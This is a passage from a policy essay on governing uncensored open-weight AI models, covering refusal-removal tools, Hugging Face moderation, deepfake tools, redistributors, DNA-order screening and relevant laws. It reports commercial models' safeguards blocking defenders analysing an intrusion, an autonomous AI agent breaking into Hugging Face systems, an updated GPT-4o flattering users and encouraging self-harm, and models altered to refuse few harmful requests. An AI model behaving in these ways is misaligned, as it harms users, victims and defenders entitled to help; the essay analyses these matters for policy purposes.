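That is about a quarter of the lower threshold (3.3 × 10^22) and about 0.2% of the higher one, so a hobbyist who repeated Anthropic's work would still not count as a provider.

The Commission uses computing power as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The proxy works tolerably well for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but it fails for removing refusals, which Heretic can do in minutes.

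Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a limit low enough to cover Heretic would also cover a teacher who fine-tunes a model to mark Welsh homework. Regulators could instead write a rule that places duties on anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result. Such a rule would need an exception for researchers, since FAR.AI and Anthropic both removed safeguards to measure the danger. It would also be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders in other countries.

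### What a developer can do before release

A developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

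Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. This held up fairly well against tampering in biology but would be harder to do for hacking. They can also offer the model through their own servers first, to see how people misuse it before they release the weights. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks. Developers can also keep the weights private, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

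Withholding weights is the most effective option, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model, which they can't do fully through a company's servers. Open weights also spread control over AI among more people. If the leading companies all stopped publishing weights, a few firms would decide what everyone else may ask AI. Weidmann gives avoiding that outcome as a reason for Heretic.

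Safeguards on commercial models can also block defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. The company tried to use commercial frontier models to help analyse the logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face then used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reports that the attacker was an agent built with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

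This is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for uncensored models, because Hugging Face used a model from a company that does train in some refusals. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance, although a company under attack can't wait a week for approval.

A restriction in one country has limited effect when developers elsewhere keep publishing models. Roughly half of the new uncensored models in recent counts are built on Chinese base models, so an American rule on releasing weights would still leave hobbyists many models to modify. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The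 Record.

Neither proposal would do much about hobbyists. The first applies to contractors and infrastructure operators, and a hobbyist running Qwen at home is neither. The second would give hobbyists more base models to choose from. It could still help a little if American developers filtered their data and tested for tampering before release, and if their models were good enough that people preferred them.

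### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face can remove a model in minutes, and its content policy gives it many grounds to do so. The policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, as well as sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Extracts collected by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, show that uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their content could help someone make child abuse or pro-terror material. The company can also suspend accounts.

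It's unclear whether the policy allows uncensored models. A model with its refusals removed will write malware, but the person who removed them hasn't necessarily designed it for that. Stokel-Walker, reporting for Transformer in November 2026, found that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same creator, with a plainer name, was still on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. By the creator's own account, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

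If the two files behave alike, people can still do the same things with the model, and the removal changed only how its creator advertises it. Hugging Face was also inconsistent about advertising. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that their makers openly promoted for cyberattacks, including one said to have produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

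GitHub takes a similar approach to synthetic media. It bans projects designed for or promoting child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images, and judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This protects people with legitimate reasons, such as security testers, but it also makes the ban easier to evade, since an uploader can publish the same weights with a bland description.

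Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain why moderating a model marketplace is harder than moderating a social network. A moderator can decide whether a photograph breaks the rules by looking at it. A model can also contain forbidden content, but because it is an open-ended tool, the moderator has to guess how thousands of strangers will use it.

The main obstacle to reviewing the 6,500 models is deciding what a reviewer should look for, and researchers who know the subject well disagree about that. Andrew Arditi, whose work on refusals underlies much of the uncensoring, told Stokel-Walker he felt torn. Staff time is a smaller obstacle. At half an hour per model, the review would take 3,250 hours, or a little under two years of one person's work, which Hugging Face could easily afford.

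A complete ban on uncensored models would be simple to apply, but it would also remove models that novelists, police trainers and safety researchers use. Many of the files would move to other sites, though the ban would still have some effect because casual users tend to go where downloading is easiest. A narrower rule could reasonably be based on Alan Woodward's distinction between a criminal who can remove safeguards and a site that gives everyone the result. Hugging Face could, for instance, keep altered versions of small, weak models but require people to identify themselves before downloading altered versions of models with strong hacking skills.

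### Models that run on the host's own machines

Hugging Face has much less excuse when it runs the model itself. Its "Spaces" feature lets people use a model in a web browser without installing anything. The non-profit AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined the most widely used Spaces and set up some of its own to see what visitors would ask for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Multiplying the two gives

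0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 61%

so about three in five of all requests had that aim. The victims were overwhelmingly women, and some were children.

AI Forensics also gave nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces an AI-made picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking their output.

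The 61% may not be typical of Spaces. Visitors to an image editor set up by researchers aren't a random sample of the site's users, and most Spaces have nothing to do with editing photographs. The test with nine Spaces is more direct evidence, because it shows what a stranger could get from popular tools on a given day. A filter on a Space works like a filter on Grok, and users can't switch it off. The privacy objection is also weaker than for software run at home, since the user has already sent the picture to somebody else's computer.

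In 2025, Transformer and 404 Media found hundreds of tools on Hugging Face for making sexual deepfakes of female celebrities, and the company removed some after the outlets reported them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still on the site. Most of the users identified earlier still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. Hugging Face also automatically scans uploads for malicious code, according to the *Hugging Face* page of the Australian regulator eSafety, but this doesn't protect the women the models depict.

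On 30 July, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter with questions for the company about its enforcement.

### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia will soon be responsible for these decisions if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through. Huang (2026) announced the $12.93 billion agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He says 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models, and he promises that it will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation, but not uncensored models or deepfakes.

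Nvidia profits from a large and varied supply of downloadable models because it sells the graphics cards people run them on. But it is a far bigger target for lawsuits and legislation than a start-up, which gives it a reason to limit that supply, and it can easily pay for reviewers.

The purchase makes moderation at this point more powerful, and therefore more worrying, because one company would sell most of the chips, publish many of the models and run the main library where people find other developers' models. Fortune (2026) describes a debate about whether Nvidia will subtly steer developers towards its own hardware. A firm in that position could also remove a rival's model and call it a safety decision. Such abuse would be easier to detect if the firm published its reasons for each removal and allowed appeals to somebody outside it.

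### Removing a redistributor

For a site with limited time for enforcement, redistributors look like a better target than the people who make uncensored models. More than 1,000 people make these models, but three redistributor accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

10a Labs reports that one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, after the count ended. It doesn't give the reason, so the owner may have deleted them. The account had published 936 copies, which 10a Labs says persist as downstream copies elsewhere. It doesn't report how many survived or how often people still download them. The case is good evidence that removing an account doesn't eliminate its models, but it doesn't show whether fewer people use them.

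Even without all three, 3,959 of the 8,164 copies would remain, an average of more than one for each of the 3,471 originals. The copies are unevenly spread, so some originals would have none, but the popular ones would almost certainly still have several. Anyone with the same free software can also convert a model, so the work is easy to replace.

Concentration among redistributors is more useful for slowing new releases than for removing old ones. If a strong base model came out tomorrow, somebody would publish an uncensored version within hours, and the big redistributors would normally convert it soon after. Requiring them to wait, or to skip models with serious hacking ability, might delay easy access by days or weeks, and defenders could use that time to fix vulnerabilities. The requirement wouldn't stop a criminal who can do the conversion.

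Banning the accounts would disrupt a lot of lawful use. The smallest of the three accounts has converted over 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted 364 of them as uncensored copies. A ban would therefore remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. Removing individual files is fairer but takes more work, because each compressed version is a different file.

Ollama may be a more effective place to intervene than any redistributor, because so many developers get their uncensored models through it. If Ollama dropped these models from its library, people could still install them by hand, but the inconvenience would probably deter many. Ollama's users could fairly complain, since most of them have done nothing wrong.

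### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai banned AI models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. Years of criticism had not brought about a ban. Journalists had reported on sexual images made with the site's models since 2023. That December, OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power, cut ties with it after 404 Media showed that people could use the platform to make images that might count as child pornography, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai went on hosting models of real people for another year and a half.

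Users then moved many of the models to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 that had been on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai, so about one in seven had reappeared if the two counts cover the same kind of model. The rest may be on other sites or on private disks. The ban probably still reduced casual use substantially, because Civitai had offered search, tags and sample pictures in one place, and a model that people can't find gets few new users. Nobody seems to have measured the reduction.

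Cutting off payments works only against people who need them. The people who uploaded likeness models earned almost nothing in tips, so losing that income would have little effect on them. The approach is much more promising against nudify services, which charge their customers and can't easily collect the money without card companies, app stores or cryptocurrency exchanges.

The objection is that payment companies aren't accountable to anyone in particular. They can't easily tell illegal explicit images from legal ones, and they have a commercial reason to avoid both. Civitai said its card processor dropped it in the same month because the site still allowed explicit AI images, many of which are lawful pictures of people who don't exist. A court would have had to explain such a decision, and Civitai could have appealed.

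### Screening DNA orders

In biology, a supplier can sometimes stop a dangerous project before it starts. According to CSIS, the two Canadian scientists who recreated horsepox ordered pieces of its DNA by mail. A DNA supplier can check each order against a list of dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is.

American law requires little of this screening. Special safeguards cover the 63 agents and toxins on a federal list, or about 150 items once export controls are included. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, writes in Asia Times that screening is mostly voluntary for other orders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included biosecurity measures, but the Trump administration revoked it. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with government grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. It never applied to hobbyists, who have no such grants. In May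 2025, an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would make screening mandatory. It was still a proposal when Turner wrote, and he notes that it doesn't yet deal with AI-designed sequences that current screening can't recognise. CSIS has the same worry about lists, which can't include an organism that nobody has designed yet, but it says that designing one is considerably beyond the best current AI systems.

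For hobbyists, the bigger weakness is that screening is voluntary. A novice with a chatbot would most likely try to copy a known pathogen, which screening against a list can catch. Someone able to design a new one would already be an expert. But a list doesn't help if the customer can order from a supplier that doesn't use it, and CSIS describes screening as uneven across the industry. Requiring screening by law would therefore reduce the risk from independent actors more than better detection software would, at least for now. Congress can't directly regulate suppliers abroad, so it would also need import rules or agreements with other countries.

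Mandatory checks could shut out legitimate amateurs. If a supplier accepts only customers with a university or company address, a carefully run community laboratory would lose access along with someone working alone at home. The law could let community laboratories register and vouch for their members, many of whom already follow voluntary safety codes. That would also give people working alone a reason to join one.

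Turner describes another business that could check its customers. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments in a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out instructions sent over the internet. Such a service could spare a novice the practical work that most people in Active Site's trial failed to complete. But its operator sees every experiment and can refuse to run it, and no one has that control over work done in a garage. Turner writes that existing rules for biological research don't account for this kind of automation.

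Screening DNA orders has limits even if every supplier takes part. None of the attackers described earlier, from the Rajneeshees to the man in Cologne, needed to order synthetic DNA. Screening guards mainly against someone trying to make a virus from its genetic sequence, which is much harder than what those attackers did but could be far deadlier.

### Laws on images and tools

Criminal law can reach an independent actor of any size. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

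That duty began too late to help the women whom Grok's users digitally undressed in January. It also wouldn't have covered many of the images, because the Act applies to nudity and sexual acts, not to pictures of women in bikinis. The Act covers images but not the models that make them, so a likeness model can stay online until somebody publishes an image it produced.

In Britain it was already illegal to share such images, and since February 2026 it has also been illegal to create them or ask someone else to. On paper, this covers a person who makes a fake at home and shows nobody. The law on tools took longer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* examined Hugging Face's deepfake models in 2025 and reported that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing them at the time.

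The British government had already proposed to change this for the worst tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Under such an offence, police can act on the model itself without having to prove that a suspect made a particular image. In December 2025 the government also promised to ban nudify tools.

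A ban on possession is much easier to justify for models trained on pictures of abused children than for uncensored chatbots, because nobody has a lawful use for such a model, while uncensored chatbots have many. General image generators can also produce this material, but limiting the offence to tools made or adapted for that purpose avoids criminalising people who have ordinary Stable Diffusion.

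Such laws can obstruct safety research. A developer who checks whether a model will produce child abuse images risks committing a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child-protection groups, run these checks.

Hacking, fraud and extortion are already illegal, so new offences covering them would add little. Finding the offender is harder. Japanese police caught the teenagers who had used ChatGPT, and a company's records can help identify someone who uses a hosted model. When someone runs the model at home, investigators have to start from the victim, the money or an informant.

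Searching home computers for altered models would be a poor substitute and a serious invasion of privacy. If a million people had an uncensored model and 1,000 of them intended serious harm, a search that found every copy would put 999 innocent people under suspicion for each dangerous one. Police would still have to work out which people were dangerous.
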